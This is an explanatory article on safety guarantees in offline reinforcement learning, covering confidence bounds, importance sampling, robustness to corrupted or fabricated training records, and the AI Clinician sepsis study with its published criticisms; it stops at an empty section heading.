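# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning when some of the training data are corrupted

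## What a high-confidence learning algorithm promises, and what it assumes about its data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The best-known form works by trial and error, which is too dangerous when a bad decision can injure someone. Researchers have therefore also developed a batch form, in which the program uses only records of past decisions by people or older software to propose a better decision rule. They have suggested using such methods for insulin dosing, hospital treatment and online advertising.

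A policy that looks better than the current one on past data may perform worse in use. High-confidence algorithms, also known as Seldonian algorithms, limit the probability of returning a worse policy to at most δ, a small value chosen by the user, typically 0.05 or 0.01. This guarantee assumes that the data are accurate. Real data contain typing errors, gaps, readings from faulty devices and occasionally forged entries, and a few of these can be enough to invalidate the guarantee.

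### A small example

The technical word for a decision rule is *policy*: it gives the probability of each action in each situation. Imagine a ward that treats an infection over two days. Each day the doctor gives a low or a high dose of a drug, and by habit gives the high dose a quarter of the time. That habit is the *behaviour policy*, the rule that produced the data. A learning program now proposes giving the high dose three quarters of the time. Its proposal is the *evaluation policy*, the rule under judgment. (A real policy would respond to the patient's temperature, blood pressure and so on, which together make up the *state*. These two policies ignore the state to keep the sums short.)

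A *trajectory* is the record of one patient's stay, and the *return* is the total reward in that record. Here the return is the patient's health score at the end of the stay, from 0 for death to 1 for full recovery. The performance of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return it would produce over infinitely many patients.

Suppose the high dose is harmful. Patients score 0.9 after two low doses, 0.5 after low then high, 0.4 after high then low, and 0.2 after two high doses. The doctors' habit, the behaviour policy π_b, then has a value J(π_b) of about 0.69. The proposal, the evaluation policy π_e, has a value J(π_e) of about 0.34, roughly half as much. The program has access only to the records, not to these values.

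### The guarantee

Let D be the data, a the algorithm and a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns. The guarantee is

Pr( J(a(D)) ≥ J(π_b) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is one case of a wider scheme, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The published version is *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). The user chooses a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero meaning too much of it, and the algorithm must satisfy Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ. Setting g(π) = J(π_b) − J(π) gives the formula above. The scheme is meant to move work from the user to the designer. A doctor, for example, only has to recognise a bad outcome in a record, and the algorithm finds which policies cause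 such outcomes.

The only randomness in the formula is in the data. The formula limits how often the algorithm would return a policy worse than the doctors' habit if one could collect new data many times and run the algorithm on each batch. It makes no sense to call a particular policy "95% safe", because that policy either is worse than the doctors' habit or is not.

The 2019 paper demonstrated the approach on a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before meals, and the constraint was that dangerously low blood sugar should not become more common. Over 200 trials, a conventional algorithm often proposed policies that made it more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge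 that the scheme does not address harms the user never thought to specify.

### From records to a decision

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out the procedure that later work has mostly followed. The algorithm first puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set. It searches the training set for the candidate policy with the highest predicted performance among those it predicts will pass a safety test. For the safety test, it uses only the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, a number that the true performance exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the existing policy stays in use.

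The user chooses the performance threshold in the 2015 version, whereas later work on corrupted data uses J(π_b), which is assumed to be known. In practice, a user might substitute a cautious overestimate.

The split matters because searching and testing on the same records raises the chance of error. If each of two policies has a chance δ of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 2δ, and a serious search considers far more than two. Testing a single candidate on records not used in the search avoids this problem, but only for a single run. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives the error bound for repeated runs as the number of runs times δ. At δ = 0.05, that bound reaches 1 after twenty runs, so it no longer guarantees anything.

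Recent papers still use this design. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits the sample in the same way and adopts a new policy only if a lower bound on the improvement passes the test. *SNPL* (2025) uses as a baseline a split-and-test method that returns to the old policy if any bound on a protected outcome falls below zero.

False records in the test set can undermine the safety guarantee. False records in the training set can lead the algorithm to propose an unsafe candidate, but a sound safety test will still reject it with probability at least 1 − δ.

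### Judging a policy nobody has tried

The test needs an estimate of J(π_e), and no patient in the ward has ever received treatment under π_e. Estimating its performance anyway, from data gathered under another policy, is *off-policy evaluation*. The usual tool is the importance weight: how many times likelier a trajectory's actions are under the evaluation policy than under the behaviour policy. For trajectory i it is a product over the decisions in the record,

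wᵢ = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the action and sₜ the state at step t. In the ward, a high dose contributes 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 and a low dose 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. Writing gᵢ for the return and n for the number of trajectories, ordinary importance sampling (IS) and weighted importance sampling (WIS) are

IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢgᵢ

WIS = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here are four patients, one for each pattern of doses.

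| Patient | Doses | Return g | Weight w | w × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low, low | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.1 |
| B | low, high | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | high, low | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | high, high | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |

The last column adds up to 2.8 and the weights to about 11.1, so IS is 2.8 / 4 = 0.70 and WIS is 2.8 / 11.1 ≈ 0.25.

The true value is 0.34, so neither estimate is good, with IS too high and WIS too low. IS even places the harmful policy slightly above the doctors' habit at 0.69, because the sample is unlucky. Only one patient in sixteen gets two high doses under the behaviour policy, but one in four does here, and that patient's weight of 9 is far larger than the others. Over many samples such errors cancel out and the IS estimates average exactly 0.34, so IS is called unbiased. WIS is usually biased in small samples but varies much less, and when returns lie between 0 and 1 its estimates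 always do too, whereas IS estimates can fall outside that range. Both methods need the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking any action that the evaluation policy might take, because otherwise the records hold no evidence about that action.

Lower variance does not protect against picking the wrong policy. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) describes a chain of ten positions in which stepping back to the start earns 1 point immediately, while moving forward earns nothing until the far end, where each further step earns 10. The paper compares a short-sighted policy with a far better patient one, using 1,000 clean trajectories. Importance sampling (IS) ranked the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling (WIS), which has lower variance, did so about 95% of the time, because the behaviour policy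 rarely reached the rewards at the far end.

### Hoeffding's inequality

A safety test therefore cannot rely on the estimate alone. It subtracts a margin for bad luck, and the classic source for that margin is Hoeffding's inequality. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent quantities that all have the same expected value μ and all lie between 0 and M. The chance that their average overshoots μ by t or more is at most exp(−2nt² / M²). Set this chance equal to δ and solve for t. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

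μ ≥ (1/n) Σ Xᵢ − M √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

In the safety test, each Xᵢ is a weighted return wᵢgᵢ, so the average is the IS estimate and μ is J(π_e). The right-hand side is the lower bound. In the ward example, M is 9, the largest weight times the largest return. With four patients and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 5.5 and the lower bound is about −4.8. The test correctly rejects the harmful policy, but with so few patients it would reject any policy.

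Cutting the ward's margin to 0.1 requires about 12,100 test patients. If treatment lasted three days, M would be 27 and the test would need about 109,000 patients. Each further day of treatment multiplies the number of patients by nine.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found the same growth on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. From 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was around 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion, so Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. Their own inequality gave a lower bound of 0.154. It cuts off the extreme upper tail, a technique related to the clipping that later serves as a defence.

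Others accept a weaker guarantee by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed. In a regression example in a 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues, the Hoeffding version needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 1,500. They call the t-test version quasi-Seldonian because its error rate is only approximately δ.

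### What the bound takes for granted

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution, which makes it look almost free of assumptions. It has three that matter here.

The records must be independent. If one patient is entered twice under different names, the algorithm counts two pieces of evidence when there is only one. WIS violates this condition because it divides by the total of the weights, which makes every term depend on all the others. Designers often use it anyway because it works better in practice and needs less data, but the formal guarantee no longer applies.

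The weighted returns must have a known, finite range. For importance sampling (IS), M depends on the two policies and the trajectory length, and the designer can compute it before seeing any data.

The records must also be true. This condition is implicit in the phrase "the same expected value μ", because a weighted return has expected value J(π_e) only if the behaviour policy chose the recorded actions and the recorded rewards followed. Suppose a clerk enters patient D's score as 1.0 instead of 0.2. The IS estimate rises from 0.70 to 2.5, an impossible score, and the WIS estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.90. The margin does not change, since it depends only on M, n and δ, and it allows only for an unlucky sample of true records.

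The whole approach also assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2015 that the guarantee becomes approximate when this assumption fails. Later extensions, listed in Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, deal with changing environments and corrupted data.

### Three models of corruption

To say anything exact about false records, one has to state what sort of falsehood is possible and how much of it.

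*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) considers an adversary who adds k fabricated trajectories to n clean ones. All the clean trajectories remain in the data, so the same number of fabricated ones does less damage as n grows. In the ward, ten fabricated trajectories can raise the IS estimate by at most about 0.09 with 1,000 true patients, and by at most 0.0009 with 100,000.

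In the replacement model, an adversary inspects the whole data set and replaces a share ε of the records with arbitrary ones. Collecting more data does not dilute the corruption, because the number of false records grows with the data set. With ε at 1%, the ward's IS estimate can move by up to 0.09 however many patients there are. The adversary can also choose which true records to remove, and would start with the strongest evidence against the bad policy. This model is still closely related to the one in which the adversary only adds records. Ozisik and Thomas point out that, once the originals are gone, someone who replaces k trajectories must solve the same problem as someone who adds k.

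**Small changes.** In this type of corruption, many records are slightly wrong but none is very wrong. If every health score is off by at most 0.05, WIS changes by at most 0.05, and IS by at most 0.05 times the average weight, which is close to 1 in a large clean sample. Errors in recorded actions can have a much larger effect. If one wrong entry changes patient B's first dose from low to high, the weight goes from 1 to 9. A limit on small changes therefore has to specify which quantity is small.

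### Why imagine an adversary

Most errors in hospital data are accidental. Ozisik and Thomas mention missing entries, device faults and the doctors' handwritten notes behind one study of sepsis treatment. They still analyse an attacker who knows both policies, the performance threshold, the confidence bound, the weighting method, δ and the entire data set. If a test keeps its error below δ against every possible set of k false trajectories, it also does so against any k false trajectories produced by accident, so there is no need to model how mistakes occur. Inspecting the data by eye would not reliably remove false trajectories, since a rare but real event can look fabricated.

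Using an adversary to stand in for accidental corruption overstates the damage, as the ward example shows. The adversary's best single record has two high doses and a perfect score, for a weighted return of 9. If an accident instead scrambles a record, so that each dose is set by a coin flip and the score is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the weighted return averages about 1.4. Over a ten-day treatment, the adversary's record would have a weighted return of 59,049, and the scrambled one would average about 83. A worst-case limit can therefore be too pessimistic about accidents, by a factor that grows with every decision in the trajectory. Scrambled records still push the estimate up, since a true record in the ward contributes only 0.34 on average. They do so by favouring dose patterns that the doctors seldom chose.

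The analysis is also pessimistic in assuming that the candidate really is worse than the behaviour policy. Ozisik and Thomas make this assumption in defining α-security, their measure of robustness based on this attacker, and do not address how often a sensible search would propose such a candidate.

Assuming an adversary does not overstate how many records can be corrupted by accident. The guarantee holds only if at most k records are corrupted. A miscalibrated pump corrupts every record that involves it, all in the same direction, and if there are more than k of these, the analysis does not apply, even though the fault was accidental.

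### Accepting a bad policy, rejecting a good one

A safety test can mistakenly accept a policy that is worse than the current one or reject a policy that is better. The guarantee limits only the first kind of error, so an algorithm that always kept the current policy would satisfy it without ever improving the policy.

Wrongful rejection is common even with clean data. *CSPI-MT*, a 2024 paper on choosing treatment cut-offs, notes that when variance is high and the signal is weak, the split-and-test method often fails its safety test and changes nothing. It proposes testing several candidates at once, with bounds that hold for all of them together. Wrongful rejection keeps patients on their present treatment, which is bad for them if that treatment is poor, but it leaves them no worse off than before. Ozisik and Thomas therefore restrict their attacker to getting bad policies accepted, which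 is also the failure in most of the cases that follow.

With IS, adding records makes it easier to get a bad policy accepted than to block a good one, because weighted returns cannot fall below zero but can rise as high as M. If the IS estimate from 100 ward patients is 0.34, one fabricated trajectory can raise it to 0.43 but can lower it by less than 0.004. An adversary who can delete records has more room to block a good policy, since the policy's high estimate may depend on a few heavily weighted patients who did well.

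## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Two of the main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when to start, so past records show similar patients being treated differently, and a learning program needs that variety.

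Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system called the AI Clinician on hospital records. They chose its policy by a lower confidence bound, using weighted importance sampling (WIS). They say nobody had described this kind of bound in biomedical research before.

### From patient records to a policy

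The training data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis. They tested on another 79,073 admissions to hospitals across the United States, taken from the device maker Philips's eRI database. For each patient they extracted 48 variables over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis and divided the record into 4-hour steps.

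A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each step's group served as the patient's state. The action was the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given during the step. Each treatment had five levels, from no dose to a high dose, so there were 25 possible actions. The return was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. The second database recorded only deaths in hospital, so the researchers used those instead.

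They then counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The counts formed a simplified model of how patients respond to treatment, and they used a standard algorithm to compute the policy with the highest expected return in that model.

The researchers ran this procedure 500 times, each time training on a different random 80% of the Boston admissions and evaluating the policy on the other 20% with WIS. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, a patient's importance weight drops to zero as soon as the doctor does something else. For the evaluation, the researchers therefore let the policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions.

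The researchers used bootstrapping to find a lower bound. This method draws many artificial data sets from the real one, with some patients appearing several times and others not at all, and computes the estimate on each. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate depends on chance. The researchers kept the model with the highest 95% lower bound.

On the second database, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, or about 0.92 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Clinicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI policy would have given them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

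### What the lower bound is worth

The procedure resembles a safety test but lacks its guarantee because, as noted in the study, WIS and bootstrapping are both approximate. Bootstrapping only reuses patients already in the data, so if the few patients with large weights all survived, they also survive in every artificial data set, and the lower bound comes out too high.

Choosing among 500 models by their lower bounds further raises the chance of error. The second database largely corrects for this because its patients' data were not used to choose the model.

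The clinicians' policy is uncertain too. Importance weights are calculated as if the behaviour policy were known, but nobody knows the probability that a doctor would have chosen each dose, so the researchers had to estimate it from the records for each state. When they kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

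A rough calculation suggests that 84.5 is too high. The study discounts the final reward by 1% for each step before it arrives. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, gives an average record length of about 14 steps in the Boston data. A survivor with a record of that length earns about 87 instead of 100. On that basis, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients in the second database who died in hospital. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1.4%. For 84.5 to be right, better doses of two familiar treatments would have to prevent roughly nine in ten deaths, in a disease for which, as the 2018 study notes, new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

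### Did the data come from handwritten notes?

Ozisik and Thomas write that the data in the AI Clinician sepsis study came from doctors' handwritten notes, but the study's methods do not support this. Clinicians' notes are listed among the contents of both databases, but the 48 extracted variables are demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, fluids and vasopressors received, and fluid balance. None of these is described as coming from notes.

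Free text did enter the data through prescription labels. In the second database, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor, norepinephrine. Someone has to decide which labels refer to the drug. Missing one removes a dose from the data, and including a wrong one adds a dose that the patient never received. So handwritten notes are a poor example, but the concern about major errors still applies.

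### How errors get into the data

Missing entries are particularly dangerous. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that a gap in the treatment record looks like a lower level of treatment, and that missing measurements can lead the algorithm to assign a patient to the wrong state.

The AI Clinician's designers knew of this risk. Because they used 4-hour steps, they needed at least six treatment records per patient per day, and they excluded any hospital-year with a lower average. Together, their data-quality checks removed 331 of the 459 intensive care units in the second database. The Boston data were much more complete, with daily averages of about 20 fluid records and 31 vasopressor records. Individual patients' records can still have gaps even when the average is high enough.

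A single missing entry can greatly change a patient's importance weight. Suppose that in a certain state doctors give some fluid and no vasopressor 60% of the time, and the same fluid with a low dose of vasopressor 5% of the time. The AI policy recommends the low dose. If a patient receives it and the record is complete, that step multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20. If the vasopressor entry is missing, the record shows the more common action, which has a probability of only 0.01 / 24 under the AI policy. The step then multiplies the weight by (0.01 / 24) / 0.60, or about 0.0007, which makes the weight almost 30,000 times smaller than it would be with the complete record.

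An error in the opposite direction makes a weight that much larger. WIS is fragile because one very large weight can dominate the total. The figures in the example are not extreme. According to Komorowski and colleagues, more than 5% of clinicians took the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, a single match multiplies the weight by about 20 or more.

To clean the data for the 2018 study, the researchers looked for outliers with histograms and with Tukey's method, which flags values far outside the middle half of the data. They also converted temperatures from Fahrenheit where necessary and capped measurements at clinically plausible limits. These checks catch impossible values but miss the kinds of major error that Ozisik and Thomas have in mind, such as a normal-looking dose in the wrong patient's chart or the wrong drug at a believable dose.

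The researchers also had to fill gaps in the measurements. They carried the last value forward for a limited time and, in the Boston data, used similar records to estimate the values still missing. The learning algorithm treats an estimated value exactly like a measured one.

Timing causes further errors. The databases list a laboratory result under the time when staff took the sample, although doctors would have seen the result only later, so the AI Clinician was given information that the doctors lacked when they made their decisions. When the researchers tested this effect by moving the slow laboratory results 4 hours later, the estimate hardly changed (85.1 instead of 84.5).

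Limits on corruption in this field apply to whole trajectories, and a low error rate per step can still produce a high error rate per trajectory. A full 72-hour record has 18 steps. If 1% of steps contain an error, and the errors are independent, about 17% of full-length trajectories contain at least one. If the rate per step is 10%, about 85% do.

### What 4-hour steps do to cause and effect

The errors so far affect some patients and spare others. Dividing records into fixed time windows, a practice called binning, affects all of them.

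Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls from 70 at 8:00 to 50 at 9:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:10, and the pressure is back to 70 by 9:30 and stays at 75 from 10:00. With a reading every half hour, the average from 8:00 to 12:00 is about 69, above the usual minimum target of 65. The averaged data show a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received a vasopressor. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, warned that the AI Clinician could learn from such cases to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure.

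This is an example of look-ahead bias, because the description of the patient before the decision includes readings taken after it. The recommended remedy is to describe the patient using the previous window, here 4:00 to 8:00. That keeps later readings out but can reverse cause and effect. Blood pressure was normal before 8:00, so the doctor again appears to have given the drug to a patient who did not need it. The fall to 50 now counts as happening after the decision, as if the drug had caused it.

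Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how common such reversals are. Among patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, an intensive-care database, they found every case in which a glucose reading preceded a change in the insulin rate. When the reading and the change fell in the same window, the remedy could make the reading look like a result of the change. This happened in more than 70% of cases, and more often with wider windows. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate treatment decisions into one.

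To see how this affects the learned policies, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A trained program took the clinician's role and adjusted the insulin at irregular times. The researchers trained three algorithms on the resulting records, first with the original timing and then resampled at intervals of 10 minutes, 2 hours and 4 hours. They then used each learned policy to treat the virtual patients.

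One of the algorithms only imitates the clinician. The other two are designed to do better, and both clearly did when trained on records with the original timing. When the records were binned into 4-hour windows, all three did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the original records. Off-policy evaluation on the binned records did not reveal this, and it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved.

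The size of these effects may not carry over to sepsis. The virtual clinician acted at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how well their results generalise. They also did not test algorithms that, like the AI Clinician, first build a model of how patients respond. They evaluated policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict returns, so the experiment does not show how large the error from WIS would have been.

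Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from health records, published between 2016 and 2026, and found that 43 had resampled their data at fixed intervals. Only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions. Intervals of 4 hours are standard in work on sepsis.

Shorter windows may help, but they also have drawbacks. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared several window lengths and found the best overall performance and stability with 1 and 2 hours, although the pattern varied with the learning set-up. In the diabetes trial, resampling at 10-minute intervals left the evaluation reasonably accurate, but only one of the three algorithms improved on the clinician, and only modestly. Frost and colleagues suspect that splitting one long infusion into many small decisions gives a policy more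 chances to make errors.

### An error in every record

Binning does not fit models of corruption that limit the number or share of false trajectories, because every trajectory goes through it and nearly all of them can be distorted. When the share of false trajectories, ε, is close to 1, a worst-case analysis can guarantee nothing, since an adversary who controls all the data can produce any estimate.

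The model in which every record is slightly wrong looks more suitable, but it requires the errors to be small. Averaging over 4 hours may change a blood pressure reading by only a few points and still move the patient into a different state, where doctors usually choose different doses, so the importance weight can change a lot.

Separate test data do not solve the problem. Designers usually process all the records in the same way before splitting them, so the training and test sets contain the same distortion, and a policy that exploits it will do well on both. Adding more test data only makes the wrong estimate more precise, and the narrower confidence interval makes the policy more likely to pass the test.

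The AI Clinician's second database came from different hospitals, with different staff and recording systems. Testing on it could reveal peculiarities of the Boston data, but the researchers divided its records into the same 4-hour steps. The check on laboratory results also used those steps.

Detecting such an error requires test data that do not share it. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times of decisions and using a learning method that accounts for the time between them. In their simulation, off-policy evaluation on records with the original timing was reasonably accurate. Later work proposes having experts review the most influential records. This may catch a dose recorded in the wrong chart, but a binned record contains nothing unusual for the experts to notice.

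### Criticisms of the AI Clinician

The researchers also evaluated a policy of giving no patient fluids or vasopressors. In the most telling criticism of the study, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models, which makes little medical sense.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that WIS evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy does not benefit from the same bias, because a policy that did would mostly recommend no treatment, and the AI policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

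The reply explains the strange result but also reveals a weakness in the evaluation. Importance weighting is valid only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, and doctors see more than the 750 states describe. If they withhold drugs from patients who look well, untreated patients will do better than treated ones in the same state, whatever the drugs do. More data will not remove this bias, and a safety test based on these estimates might have accepted a policy of treating nobody. The AI policy's higher use of vasopressors distinguishes it from the no-drug policy, but it also recommends less fluid than doctors gave, and the same bias could make that recommendation look better than it is.

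*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* similarly concludes that clinicians with knowledge the model lacks may achieve better outcomes than the AI policy, even if the clinicians' policy has a lower estimated value.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the evaluation ignores the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but barely counts against an AI policy that would have acted differently, because the patient's weight is then close to zero. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the weight falls whenever the AI policy and the clinicians disagree, regardless of who is right. That is true of any single disagreement, but the choice among 500 models could still be biased, because a policy could score well by disagreeing with clinicians mainly about patients who later died.

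Jeter and colleagues built their own similar system, with 1-hour steps, from the records of 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both treatments. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the target for hours while the system recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a different group of patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They added that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. The objection is fair, and the case is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself.

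Another complaint was that the original study gave no evidence that its model of patients fitted the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and almost exactly the right length of stay. This is a weak test, because the model consists of counts from patients those same clinicians had treated. It could reproduce the clinicians' average results and still be wrong about what would happen under another policy.

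The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system for keeping blood pressure at a safe level, so that it would learn the purpose of vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues preferred to reward survival alone, citing trials in which better short-term measurements accompanied worse long-term survival. The groups disagreed less about the length of the time steps. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called 4 hours "quite coarse" and described it as an initial compromise between the available data and the need to capture rapid changes.

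### Tests with doctors and patients

In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective trials. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a trade report based on material from Imperial College London, mentions plans to try it in British hospitals and to sell it.

Trials of such systems remain rare. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested their policies prospectively on human patients, two tested them in simulation, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records. One of the three human trials concerned insulin, and none of the three was among the papers the review cites on fluid dosing in sepsis.

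Other researchers have studied how doctors respond to the advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined whether clinicians accept recommendations based on the AI Clinician. It cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%, and notes that recommendations only have an effect if doctors follow them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied how such advice affects critical-care physicians' decisions on patient cases.

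Such work also matters for the guarantee because a safety test assumes that the evaluation policy will be followed exactly. Doctors who accept some recommendations and reject others are following a different policy, which the test has not evaluated.

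## A safety test broken by 49 false trajectories in 1,549

Researchers can't tell from the sepsis records how easily false entries would mislead a safety test, because they don't know how well the AI policy would have treated those patients. In a simulator, they can find a policy's true performance by running it many times. In each of two simulators, Ozisik and Thomas took a new policy that was worse than the old one and added false trajectories to the test data until the safety test accepted it. For a test based on ordinary importance sampling (IS) and Hoeffding's inequality, adding 49 false trajectories to 1,500 true ones was enough in both simulators.

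### What the attacker can do

The attacker knows everything that goes into the test, but can only add k trajectories to the test data and cannot influence which new policy is tested. The added trajectories can be invented, or even impossible, as long as each return lies between 0 and 1.

Let i* be the largest importance weight that any trajectory could have under the two policies. Since returns go up to 1, weighted returns range from 0 to i*, and i* takes the place of M in Hoeffding's inequality. After the attack, the lower bound is

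L = (S + F) / (n + k) − i* √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ),

where S is the sum of the true weighted returns and F the sum of the false ones. For a given k, the attacker can change only F, which is largest when every false trajectory has weight i* and return 1. The best attack is therefore to add k copies of a single trajectory.

To build that trajectory, the attacker finds the state and action with the highest ratio of π_e to π_b and repeats the pair at every step. The weight i* is this ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. In the two-day ward, i* is 3², or 9. The attacker can work this out from the two policies, without looking at the data.

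### α-security

Ozisik and Thomas measure robustness by how far one would have to raise the bar to restore the guarantee. Write D for the n clean trajectories, m(D, k) for the same data after an attack m, and φ for the safety test, which returns True if the lower bound reaches the number in its third place. The test is α-secure if, for every possible attack m,

Pr( φ(π_e, m(D, k), J(π_b) + α) = True ) < δ.

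The definition assumes that the new policy is worse than the old one, that the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take, and that the test wrongly accepts the new policy with probability below δ when the data are clean. Every test is α-secure for an infinite α, because no lower bound can reach an infinite threshold, so the useful number is the smallest α for which the test is secure.

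Suppose that no attack can raise the lower bound by more than α, whatever the clean data. Then if the corrupted data pass the test with the threshold raised by α, the clean data must pass it with the original threshold, and by assumption that happens with probability below δ. Finding a suitable α therefore requires finding the most that an attack can raise the lower bound.

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) violates the third assumption, because Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. For such tests Ozisik and Thomas define quasi-α-security, which requires only that the corrupted data pass the raised threshold no more often than the clean data pass the ordinary one. A test that meets this definition is no less safe under attack than the ordinary test is on clean data, but the ordinary test may have no safety guarantee.

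For IS, the rise is the lower bound after the attack minus the lower bound before it. With A as the average weighted return in the clean data, this comes to

i* ( √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) ) + ( k / (n + k) ) ( i* − A ).

The two square roots are the margins before and after the attack. Their difference is positive because Hoeffding's inequality treats the false trajectories as extra evidence and narrows the margin accordingly. The last term is the shift in the average, since a share k / (n + k) of the records now contributes i* instead of A. The rise is largest when A is zero, meaning that every true return was zero, and then it equals

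α′ = i* ( √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) + k / (n + k) ).

This can be slightly higher than necessary, because the old policy may never produce a data set in which every return is zero. Ozisik and Thomas accept the overestimate because finding the exact value would require knowing how trajectories are distributed.

In the ward, the two square roots nearly cancel, so α′ is close to the most that the false records can shift the IS estimate. For ten false records and 100,000 true ones, that maximum shift is 0.0009. If the ward required the lower bound to exceed the doctors' performance by 0.0009, ten false records could not break the guarantee.

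This simple remedy doesn't work for longer trajectories because i* grows exponentially with trajectory length. A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper remarked that an α of 1 or more seems pointless when no policy can perform better than 1, yet the formula nearly always gives such values. The published paper treats these values as a finding, since they mean that an attacker can make the worst possible policy look like the best.

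α′ measures how far k false trajectories can move the lower bound. A large α′ does not mean they will break the test, because the bound may start far below the bar. Ozisik and Thomas therefore warn against ranking estimators by α′. In their experiments, WIS failed after a single false trajectory, even though it has a much smaller α′ than IS.

### The two simulators

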